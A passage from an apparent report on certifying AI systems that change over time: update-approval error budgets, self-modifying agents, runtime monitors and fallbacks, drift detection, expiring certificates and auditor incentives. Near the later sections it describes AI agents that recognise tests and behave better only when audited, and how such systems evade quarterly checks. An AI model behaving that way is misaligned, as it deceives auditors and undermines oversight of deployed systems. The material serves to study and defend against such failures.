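| 2 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| 3 | −0.0375 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 20 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

After two updates, the software is worse than the original on both measures. After twenty, software that initially detected 79 per cent of cases would detect about 66 per cent, even though every decision had followed the rule correctly.

### Limiting errors over time

A regulator could approve every update, approve none, compare each one with the last approved version, or compare each one with the first. Feng and colleagues tried all four policies, using a 5 per cent error rate for each comparison, and designed two more that control errors over time.

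They call an approval bad if the new version would be an unacceptable update to even one of the versions approved before it. This definition catches bio-creep, because a version can be acceptable compared with its immediate predecessor and still be a bad approval. The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of W periods:

BAC(T) = E[number of bad approvals from period T − W to period T]

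The first of their policies keeps this count at or below an allowance, α. Each proposal s uses up a part of the allowance, αₛ, which is the largest chance the assessor will accept of wrongly approving it. The policy requires that

Σ αₛ ≤ α

where the sum covers every proposal whose testing deadline falls within the window. When a deadline drops out of the window, the company can spend that part of the allowance again.

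In the simulations α was 0.2 and W was 15. A company that proposed one version per period and divided the allowance equally between the current period and the previous 15 would test each update at an error rate of 1.25 per cent instead of 5.

The policy compares a proposal with every earlier approved version, starting with the oldest and moving on to the next only if the proposal passes. A bad proposal can be approved only if it passes the first comparison that it should fail, so the chance of wrongly approving it is no higher than the chance of error in that one comparison, however many versions there are.

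With a moving window, the expected number of bad approvals can keep growing. If the grid company updated its model monthly for ten years, the same settings would allow up to 1.5 expected bad approvals in total. An infinitely long window would keep the lifetime figure at 0.2, but the company would never regain the error allowance it had used, and eventually even an excellent update would have little chance of approval.

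The other policy allows the company more bad approvals if it makes real progress. It limits the ratio between the number of bad approvals and one plus the number of new "benchmarks", which are approved versions that have proved superior to the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues left ordinary approvals out of the second number because a manufacturer could inflate their count by switching back and forth between two versions that were each acceptable compared with the other.

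### What the policies achieved

The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the first, the proposed versions slowly got worse, as described above. In the second, they improved for 15 periods and then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the developer kept retraining on a growing set of data, so most updates were good.

| Policy | Slow decline: final version | Rise and fall: final version | Growing data: average over the run |
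|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Compare with last version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Compare with first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Limit bad approval count | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| Limit bad approvals per benchmark | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |

Comparing each update with the last version let through about nine updates during the slow decline, and sensitivity fell by seven points. Comparing with the first version prevented most of that loss but didn't protect later gains. In the second simulation, the software improved from about 0.70 to about 0.80 and then declined, because the policy approved mediocre versions that were still better than the original. The two error-controlling policies did well in both simulations because they compared each proposal with all approved versions.

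The cautious policies were slower to approve good updates. With growing data, average sensitivity was 0.825 under the bad approval count policy, 0.840 when each update was compared with the last version, and 0.922 when everything was approved. Most of the loss in average sensitivity came from delay, since the final versions were almost equally good (0.952 compared with 0.958 for approving everything). In another simulation, where every proposal was a large improvement, the averages were 0.753, 0.771 and 0.790, in the same order. In a hospital, such a delay could mean missed diagnoses, so a cautious policy can also harm patients.

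Feng and colleagues ran each simulation only 50 times. The error-controlling policies made no bad approvals in the first two simulations, but by the rule of three, they could still make a bad approval in up to 6 per cent of runs. The mathematical proof that the policies stay within their limits is better evidence, though it depends on some strong assumptions.

### When conditions change

The main assumption is that future patients resemble those in the test data. In one simulation the patients changed but the ranking of the versions did not, and the bad approval count still stayed low. The policy failed when the ranking changed. The developer proposed versions that were worse on average but better at certain times, and the policy approved some of them. Final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating.

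On the grid, this problem can vary predictably with the seasons. A version that is better in mild weather and worse in severe cold could pass every test from April to October, then fail in January. The assessor should therefore compare versions separately for each season, or at least not approve an update on summer data alone.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, offers a policy for changing conditions that runs several approval strategies side by side, from trusting every update to trusting none, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. After each period, the policy multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where the loss measures how bad the strategy's predictions were and λ sets how quickly the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. With λ at 1.6, about the average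 in Feng's simulations, if one strategy's loss is 0.2 lower than another's in each period, its weight relative to the other's grows about 25-fold over ten periods.

The software can also abstain from making a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss δ. A hospital might then refer the patient to a doctor, and a grid operator could ignore the model for an evening and hold a generous fixed reserve. Feng proves that if conditions change by no more than a set amount between periods, the average expected loss will not exceed δ + ε, where ε is a chosen margin. In the simulations ε was 0.6δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss 60 per cent higher than abstaining every time would give.

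In practice the policy did much better than its guarantee. With twelve strategies to choose from, it matched or beat the best single strategy in all four simulations, two with changing conditions and two with stable ones. Feng also tested it on the records of over 40,000 intensive care patients from 2009 to 2019. The loss of a locked model rose from 0.08 to 0.10, the loss assigned to abstaining, while the new policy kept the average at around 0.08. Approving every update blindly did best, at 0.075, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Feng concludes that without the option to abstain, neither these policies nor keeping the first version locked is necessarily safe when conditions change.

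A guarantee about the average is not enough for the grid, because one bad evening can cause a blackout. The policy also blends several versions' predictions and decides randomly when to abstain, but investigators would want to know exactly which version was running before an accident.

### Error budgets for AI agents

Much of the recent work concerns AI agents that rewrite their own instructions, tools or code, and so could produce far more updates than a monthly retraining schedule. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give such a system one error allowance, δ, for its whole life. Attempt number k may spend

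αₖ = δ ÷ (k(k + 1))

which never adds up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. Each change must also prove to be a strict improvement on the current version. There is no margin for a loss, so bio-creep can only happen through wrong approvals.

This makes later improvements hard to approve. If δ is 0.05, the allowed error rate is 0.025 for the first attempt but only about 0.00045 for the tenth. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a small but real improvement had a 29 per cent chance of approval at an ordinary 5 per cent error rate, and less than a 5 per cent chance at the tenth attempt's rate. At that rate, even the best possible test on the same amount of data would have approved it less than 15 per cent of the time.

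Their experiments give only modest support for a lifetime budget. In a numerical task, 76.5 per cent of runs that relied on a quick screening test adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. None of the 2,000 runs with the budget did, though they needed about nine times as many evaluations. But a separate 5 per cent test for each change also produced no errors, and it needed fewer evaluations than the budget. In artificial simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong approval from between 3 and 4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but almost all the wrong approvals it prevented were of useless changes, not harmful ones. For infrastructure, it would make more sense to use the budget to prevent harmful updates than to prove that every update is an improvement.

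Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this method for coding agents. The tests remain valid however often the agent checks the results, and the system records how much of the allowance each decision uses. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees hold when an agent's own changes alter the data it learns from and is judged on. The grid model could have the same problem. If it forecasts a shortage and the operator asks factories to use less power, the forecast affects the demand that engineers record that evening. Sengupta also left the component that tests changes to the agent's surrounding software out of the live coding trials because it took too long to run.

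### What an assessor should require

The assessor should insist on test data that the developer has not already used. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tested 50 updates on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every update should have been rejected. The developer learned only whether each update had passed, and kept adjusting the model in whichever direction had worked. With a fixed 10 per cent error rate per test, the chance of at least one wrong approval was 75 per cent. By the end, a standard accuracy score appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

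Fresh data is scarce for the events that matter most on a grid. Suppose two versions are equally good overall, but on 10 per cent of very cold evenings one succeeds where the other fails. The assessor would need about 250 such evenings to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at a 5 per cent error rate, that the new version is no more than five percentage points worse. At three a winter, that would take more than 80 years. Most of the fresh cases will therefore have to come from simulation, preferably from scenarios the assessor writes and does not show to the company.

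If the assessor has to reuse old cases, it should report only a pass or a fail and use stricter thresholds. The simplest correction divides the allowance between every test that could arise from any sequence of passes and failures. With 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests, so each gets a tiny share. The method in the 2022 study passes on the allowance from approved updates to later ones, and requires the developer to write down in advance how it would update the model if it saw no test results. The closer the real updates are to that plan, the less correction they need. In a simulation with mostly good updates, this method approved an average of 5.5 out of 15, compared with two under the simplest correction. A company with a change control plan would already have written much of what the method requires.

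A model can also score higher after an update because the new test data is easier. In an example from *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a paper by FDA scientists (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update, but the old version would also have scored 0.8 on the new data. A new grid model could look better for the same reason after a mild winter. The assessor should therefore run both versions on the new data, and run the new version on older data to check that it has not lost earlier abilities. Burgon and colleagues give older data less weight, which suits a changing hospital population. With monthly updates, their default setting would give a cold spell from a year ago about a quarter of one per cent of the weight of the latest data. They allow other weights, and a grid assessor should keep severe winters at full weight.

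The assessor also needs a reference version that does not change with every update. US law has such a rule for manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan. An updated version can become a reference only after the agency has cleared it in a new submission.

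China's medical device regulator also uses a fixed reference. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that the regulator treats retraining on new data as a major change if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. Minor updates do not change that reference, which helps limit bio-creep. However, a small test set will rarely reveal a statistically significant difference, so the manufacturer with the least evidence may find it easiest to call an update minor. A non-inferiority test is better here because the manufacturer has to show that any loss in performance is small.

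For the grid model, version 4.2 could be the fixed reference, but the simulations suggest comparing each update with later approved versions too. A simple rule for holding reserve could provide a further check, like a placebo in a drug trial. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the reference drug's original placebo trials.

The total error allowance should cover every attempt, including failed ones, and the company should not be able to restart the count by renaming the product. Feng, Emerson and Simon doubt that an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. They suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. This would suit a certifier, which could use each review to examine the total change since the last one, then renew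 the allowance and choose a new reference version.

Because some bad updates will still get through, the operator must be able to restore an earlier version. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a self-modifying agent system that records which problems each change should fix and which it might cause, so that later evaluations can trigger a return to the previous version. On the grid, the earlier version may be out of date by the time the operator needs it. The company should keep testing it on current data, which it would already be doing if it compared every update with the version before.

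## How a changing system is limited and watched in service

The grid operator can restore an earlier version only after noticing that the new one is bad, and a grid can fail within minutes. Engineers in aviation and robotics often deal with this problem through runtime assurance, which limits what the software can do, whichever version is running. It matters most for software that acts on its own, so suppose the operator has now let the grid model start and stop reserve power stations without an engineer's approval.

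### The monitor and the fallback

The best-known design is Simplex, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, traces to work by Sha in 2001. The learning controller proposes an action, and a monitor checks whether the action would keep the system inside a safe region. If it wouldn't, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over.

The same design can protect against a human's mistakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier.

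The safe region has to leave out any state from which the fallback can no longer rescue the system. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but braking can't save it. If a is the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce, a car at distance d from the wall is safe only while its speed v satisfies

v ≤ √(2ad)

Start-up time matters on the grid in the same way as braking distance. Suppose the operator must always hold 800 megawatts of reserve, enough to replace its largest power station. Evening demand is using up the reserve at 20 megawatts a minute, and a reserve station takes 20 minutes to start. The fallback, a fixed rule that starts stations in a set order, must therefore take over while 800 + 20 × 20 = 1,200 megawatts remain. If the monitor triggered the fallback at 800 megawatts, it would be 20 minutes too late.

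Engineers can work out the safe region in advance, or have the monitor continuously simulate what would happen if the fallback took over now. Simulation works better for complicated systems and changing conditions, but small errors in the data matter more the further ahead it runs. Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the learning controller. On a grid, the fallback should probably stay in charge until someone has found out why it took over, since otherwise the two controllers might repeatedly start and stop the same station.

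### What the assessor has to certify

With this design, an assessor can certify the monitor and the fallback without examining every state of the learner. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't need to repeat the verification when they change the learning controller, and that a more complex controller doesn't make the verification harder. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robot safety, gives a practical version of this rule. Where independent protection covers a hazard, the assessor mainly needs to reassess the system when the protection itself, its sensors, timing or operating conditions change.

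The guarantee comes from a mathematical model of the system, so it fails if the real system behaves very differently. In the grid example, if demand rises by 40 megawatts a minute, the monitor will act too late even if its code is correct.

The protection also makes very low accident rates easier to support with evidence. Suppose the learner creates a dangerous demand, meaning a situation in which the protection has to work, once in 1,000 hours. Suppose also that the protection fails on one such demand in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, then

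hazard rate = 1/1,000 per hour × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 hours

To show that rate by testing the whole system, it would have to run for about 340 years without a failure. If the parts were tested separately, the learner would have to run for about 3,000 hours without creating a dangerous demand, and the protection would have to handle 3,000 simulated demands correctly.

As with any redundant systems, the catch is the assumption of independence. Suppose that 1 per cent of dangerous demands also disable the protection, perhaps because the learner and the monitor read the same faulty sensor. The chance that the protection fails on a demand is then

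0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099

The hazard rate rises to about 11 per million hours, eleven times the earlier figure. Improving the monitor would hardly help, because the rate would still be 10 per million hours even if the monitor never failed independently.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns that shared failures of sensing, modelling or timing can defeat both the monitor and the fallback, and recommends testing safeguards separately and in combination. *GURU* says that the main worry of this kind in nuclear control systems is a software fault that every identical copy contains, and that the established defence is to use different designs. For the grid, this means giving the monitor its own frequency meters and not having it rely on the model's weather feed.

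Retraining can still make the system more dangerous, even if the protection is unchanged. If a new version needs the protection once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000, accidents become ten times as likely. A certificate for the protection should therefore limit how often the learner may need it, and somebody has to count how often it does. Hobbs and colleagues similarly intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in the learning controller, not to replace it.

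### NASA's learning F-15

In 2006 NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 whose flight controls included a neural network that learned during flight. The network was meant to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. It added corrections to the normal controller's commands and adjusted those corrections until the aircraft responded properly again. It ran on a single computer with no backup, whereas the conventional flight controls ran on four.

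The engineers most feared a "hardover", in which the network suddenly commands a control surface to move as far as it can and stay there. Their first monitor watched quantities such as roll rate and acceleration, and switched back to the conventional controls when any of them passed a limit. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, report unacceptable results from two simulated hardovers. In one, which pitched the nose up, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it on to about 10.5 g. In the other, which involved the roll controls, the monitor did not react, because sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

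The engineers then built a limiter that monitored the network's commands rather than the aircraft's response. It let commands change quickly within a moving window. If they kept moving in one direction, the limiter slowed them, signalled the network to stop learning and, if the movement continued, disengaged the network. With this limiter, acceleration in the same simulation peaked at about 2.3 g. The engineers tested the design by inserting a hardover at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 tests. In a few cases, the limiter was too sensitive and disengaged the network almost at once. It also restricted how fast the pilot could pull the stick.

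In the test flights, the control system froze the left half of the aircraft's moving tail, and two pilots tried to hold formation with another aircraft. The table gives their ratings for precise tracking, taken from *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007). Lower ratings are better, and anything under 4 counts as good handling. With nothing frozen, both pilots gave a rating of 2.

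| Tail surface frozen at | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its position in steady flight | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A generally did as well or better with the network on. In two of the three tests, Pilot B ended up in a rolling oscillation, with pilot and aircraft repeatedly overcorrecting. The engineers had set the network to ignore small errors so that it wouldn't learn from noise. The roll errors stayed below that threshold even during the oscillation, so the network never corrected them. Pilot A's two ratings for the first failure also show how fast people adapt, which makes it harder to tell what the network contributed.

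The safety limits don't seem to have reacted to the oscillation either. *F-15 IFCS*, a set of slides by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, reports that the only safety disengagements happened after a pilot moved the controls very aggressively. The limiter was there to prevent violent forces on the aircraft and its pilot, not to catch poor handling. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, later concluded that the network showed promise when damage made the aircraft less stable, but gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed.

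The Air Force has since reused one set of protections with very different software. Its X-62A, a modified F-16, has "safety trips" that monitor over 200 limits and that engineers proved in the late 1990s. According to the aviation publication The Air Current, this system stayed the same when the aircraft received machine-learning pilots. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency, reported no major issues in the first flights, though the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations. Human pilots on board could also switch the AI off, and Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the mock dogfights. These results are encouraging, but test flights with a safety pilot on board differ greatly from unattended service.

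### Where a monitor cannot help

A power grid has no safe fallback like a car stopping at the roadside or an aircraft circling while someone works out what to do. If too few stations are available, the fallback may have to cut off some neighbourhoods to save the rest, which is itself a serious harm. Runtime assurance can then only select the less harmful option, and the assessor has to judge whether it selects well.

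The monitor needs a limit it can check, such as 1,200 megawatts of reserve, but nobody knows how to write a similar limit for whether an AI agent has misled an engineer. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems as they run, concedes that checking each step doesn't supply a legitimate specification or replace the wider argument that the system is safe. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for physical systems that use large general-purpose models. The models would help interpret the surroundings and suggest plans, but would not control the machine directly. Zheng and colleagues still list certification over such a system's whole life as a research problem.

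A series of individually safe steps can gradually cause harm. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mostly check for immediate dangers such as a collision, and don't check whether a command will make the rest of the trip impossible. Similarly, the grid model could draw a little power from the batteries every hour, staying within its limits all afternoon, and leave them empty for the evening peak. A monitor that looked further ahead would catch this, but it would be less likely to catch a model that wears out one power station by starting it too often.

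Some monitors rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. *GURU* points out that these estimates get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when an independent check is most useful. The monitor for the grid should therefore use physical measurements and treat the model's confidence as extra information at most.

A monitor also costs money, gives attackers another target and adds parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller would do the job, or if engineers can verify the main controller completely. An operator whose fixed reserve rule already works well should ask how much fuel the learning model saves.

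### What the operator measures, and when the answer arrives

A monitor covers only the hazards somebody thought of, so the operator also has to watch for a general decline in performance. The most useful measurements often take the longest to get.

| Measurement | When the operator knows it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and other inputs | Immediately | People responding differently to the same weather |
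| Interventions by the monitor | Immediately | Hazards outside the monitor's limits |
| Forecast errors | Within hours | Errors on rare, very cold evenings |
| Whether the reserve was enough | Only if a power station fails | Evenings when the operator was lucky |

The operator can partly solve the last problem by calculating each morning whether the previous evening's reserve would have covered the loss of the largest power station. This gives a result every day instead of once every few years. By contrast, a hospital may not learn the correct diagnosis until weeks after its software made a prediction, and an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done.

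An unusual input can justify action before anything has failed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on statistical certification, suggests using the certified failure rate as the baseline for a monitor in service. The monitor would switch to a fallback when conditions move outside those the certificate covers. If the assessor tested the grid model down to minus 15 degrees and the forecast is for minus 20, the operator shouldn't wait for data on how well the model performs at that temperature.

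Within the certified conditions, a small decline is surprisingly hard to detect. Suppose the certified failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and the operator wants to know if it has doubled. The test should have at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of cases with known outcomes is approximately

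n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.002, n is about 8,000. The operator would expect 8 failures if the rate hadn't changed and 16 if it had doubled, and chance alone can easily blur that difference. (An exact calculation, which is safer with so few failures, gives about 9,000.)

A forecast every 15 minutes would produce 8,000 cases in 12 weeks, but if each day counts as only one independent case, collecting that many would take 22 years. Large declines are much easier to detect. If the failure rate rises tenfold, 300 cases are enough, and the operator could simply raise an alarm at the second failure.

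False alarms add up over repeated checks, just as wrong approvals do over repeated updates. If each monthly test uses fresh data and has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. Statisticians have designed monitors that limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often someone checks. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated one of these monitors over runs of 2,000 cases, with the failure rate rising halfway through each run. When the rate rose from 2 to 20 per cent, the monitor raised an alarm in every run, after 55 cases on average. When it rose to only 8 per cent, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45 per cent of runs. The simulations assumed that outcomes were known immediately, so real monitors would often be slower.

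### What an alarm should trigger

Some decisions can't wait for a committee and have to be automatic. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the robotics company Wybe Labs, sets out unusually specific rules. Permission would apply to one robot doing one kind of task at one site. A near miss or minor injury would automatically suspend that permission, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, would end it. The robot would also lose a level of autonomy if its routine performance fell below set limits.

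The proposal also limits a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. On its scale from 0 to 5, a robot could reach level 4 if its software is frozen or if someone approves updates first. A robot that learns on site could reach only level 3, and one that learns from a whole fleet only level 2, unless each site approves the updates. It makes sense to give less freedom to a system that can change without anyone's approval.

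The numbers are less convincing. In one example, the permission for a robot in a care home or similar institution could change from provisional to earned only after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. By the rule of three, even 400 hours without an intervention leaves an upper bound of 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate. Eide and Holt describe the values as proposals that nobody has validated.

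For the grid, three levels of response would be reasonable:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The monitor intervenes twice as often as the certificate allows for, or the weather moves outside the tested range | The assessor reviews the evidence, and engineers approve each action meanwhile |
| A near miss involves the model, the running version isn't the certified one, or a sensor for the monitor fails | The fallback takes over and the assessor suspends the certificate |
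| The company hides an incident, or can't correct the cause by an agreed date | The assessor withdraws the certificate |

The first trigger still needs enough data, because a doubling from 2 interventions to 4 may mean very little. The operator must also be able to run the grid during a suspension, even one that begins at five o'clock on a January evening, so the control room needs a fallback that its engineers have recently practised. Otherwise the operator will press the assessor to leave a doubtful certificate in place, and may well succeed.

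Suspending the model can also be the wrong choice. In another of deVadoss's simulations, the AI fails in 20 per cent of cases and the fallback in 1 per cent, so the fallback prevents an average of 0.19 failures per case. If using the fallback is more than 0.19 times as bad as a failure, it does more harm than good. A regulator that counted only the AI's failures would never notice, because switching the AI off always reduces that count. A cautious trigger is easy to defend on the grid, where an evening of extra fuel costs far less than a blackout, but harder to defend in a hospital where the fallback is a six-week wait for a specialist.

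### Certificates that expire or narrow

An alarm helps only if somebody detects the problem, but an expiry date means the company has to produce new evidence even when nothing seems wrong. Some certificates for AI already require regular checks, but the more ambitious designs are still only proposals.

| Design | How it expires or narrows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Lasts three years, with annual audits | In use for management systems |
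| AIUC-1 | Needs new tests every quarter | In use for business AI agents |
| Dynamic certification | Permitted uses grow or shrink with the evidence | Proposed |
| ARC | Permission falls or ends after set events | Proposed by a company |
| Expiring claim | Ends on a set date, after an alarm or after any change | Proposed and simulated |

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for them. The audit firm Schellman says agents are tested against thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers the audit evidence. KPMG has had one of its agents certified, and names the legal AI company Harvey and the software builder Lovable among the other holders. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recognises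 certified companies in its registry.

Quarterly tests happen far more often than the annual audits in the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, and they examine the agent's behaviour as well as its maker's procedures. But if a model changes every month, they would cover only one version in three. If an update caused a fault the day after a test, the next test would be three months away. An agent that recognises tests could also pass every quarter and behave differently in between. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, calls a new service that combines AIUC-1 with a traditional audit a "promising step" in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*. Desai, whose firm sells this kind of work, adds that better methods still need competent and independent assessors.

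Under dynamic certification, an assessor starts with a narrow permission and widens it as evidence accumulates. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that may at first fly only over the countryside in daylight. If it performs well, the assessor could allow night flights or busier areas, and could withdraw these permissions if performance fell. The paper compares this with medicines, which regulators often approve for a narrow use first. A delivery robot would go through simulation, then trials in a closed-off area with situations chosen to make it fail, before operating on real streets.

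The weak point is the step from one use to the next. A thousand safe flights over fields are little evidence that flights over a crowded square will be safe, and the assessor has to decide how much weight to give them. Under Eide and Holt's proposal they would count for nothing, because evidence from an easier environment never transfers to a harder one. That rule seems too strict for general reliability, such as whether the motors work, but about right for hazards that exist only in the harder environment. An assessor might first allow the grid model to act independently on mild summer nights, but success then would be very little evidence of how it would perform in January.

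The October 2026 proposal by deVadoss makes the certificate a statistical claim with an end date. The certificate would state the exact configuration assessed, the mix of situations the system will face, the highest acceptable failure rate, the level of confidence, how long the claim lasts and what will replace the system if the claim ends. In the paper's main example, an auditor examines 400 cases and certifies the system only if it fails in 11 or fewer. A pass supports the claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, with 97.5 per cent confidence.

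A company could cheat by declaring that its system will face an unrealistically easy mix of situations. In the simulations, this raised the chance that an unacceptable system would be certified from 0.2 to 46 per cent. A financial penalty for differences between the declared mix and the real one cut that chance to about 1 per cent. The penalty requires someone outside the company to see what the system does day to day. A grid operator could arrange this more easily than most customers could.

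The proposal also addresses AI systems that recognise tests. Before the system starts work, the auditor secretly chooses which real cases will count, and reveals the choice only afterwards. The system can't tell which cases are being audited, so it can't behave differently on them. In one simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6 per cent had 60 per cent fewer failures whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised every ordinary test, it had a 74 per cent chance of wrongly gaining a certificate, compared with 0.2 per cent under the secret method. But the audit uses real cases, so the system must already be in service. The grid operator could run the model alongside its engineers for a winter and let only the engineers' decisions take effect.

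An average failure rate can still hide frequent failures in a small group of cases. deVadoss simulated a group that made up 1 per cent of cases and failed 15 per cent of the time, while the rest failed 2 per cent of the time. An audit of 400 cases still certified the system in 85 per cent of runs. Three very cold evenings a year are slightly less than 1 per cent of all evenings, so audits could miss the grid's worst danger every time the company renewed its expiring certificate. The claim should cover those evenings separately, with evidence mostly from simulation.

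If any change ends the claim, monthly retraining would also prevent any certificate from lasting longer than a month. A grid assessor could instead certify different parts for different terms. The monitor and the fallback change rarely, so their certificate could run for several years, provided the operator keeps testing the sensors. In aviation, a standard airworthiness certificate similarly stays effective only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules. The model's permission to act alone could last one year, with a plan for updates that the assessor had approved in advance. This permission should expire in April, when losing it would matter least and the company could present data from the past winter.

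## How the assessor is chosen, paid and held to account

The grid model's permission to operate autonomously would come up for renewal every April. Under the usual arrangement, the software company would choose and pay the assessor, and only the company could dismiss it, even though two million people depend on the assessor's judgement.

Suppose the yearly assessment earns the assessor a profit of £50,000, and it expects to keep the client for ten years. Refusing a certificate could then cost it £500,000. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance of anyone ever tracing a blackout to a lenient assessment. An assessor that cared only about money would refuse a bad model only if exposure would cost it more than

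£500,000 ÷ 0.02 = £25 million

If someone rechecked enough of the assessor's work to raise the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, a penalty of £2.5 million would be enough. Most assessors also care about doing the job properly, and a reputation for rigour can be worth money. But it would be unwise to design a system that works only if assessors put careful work ahead of their income.

### How the conflict affects an assessment

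A company that expects one assessor to refuse can try another, and the public sees only the final certificate. Suppose every assessor in the market, like the one in the earlier example, passes only 20 per cent of unsafe systems. If their decisions are independent, a company that can approach three of them has a 49 per cent chance of getting an unsafe system certified. With five, the chance is 67 per cent. Assessors who use similar tests will tend to agree, which makes shopping around less useful, but companies also learn which assessors are lenient.

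The company can also get a good result from a strict assessor by narrowing what is assessed. It might ask the assessor to check average forecast error and leave out very cold evenings. Everything on the certificate would be true, but as Desai warns, customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

Many firms sell advice as well as assessments. If a firm's consultants helped design the grid model's monitor, its auditors would have to criticise their own colleagues to fail the monitor. International rules forbid management-system certifiers from selling this kind of consultancy, but those rules do not cover most AI evaluations.

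Fear of losing business can influence an assessor even when the client makes no threat. An engineer who knows that one company provides a fifth of the office's income may interpret an ambiguous result in that company's favor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether better incentives help comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required certain polluting plants to submit yearly third-party audits. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could strike off an auditor for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, so many auditors were presumably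 skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was the 473 plants that had to have these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

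1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

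Near the end of the second year, the researchers also arranged surprise back-checks at plants under the old rules. The table compares the two groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

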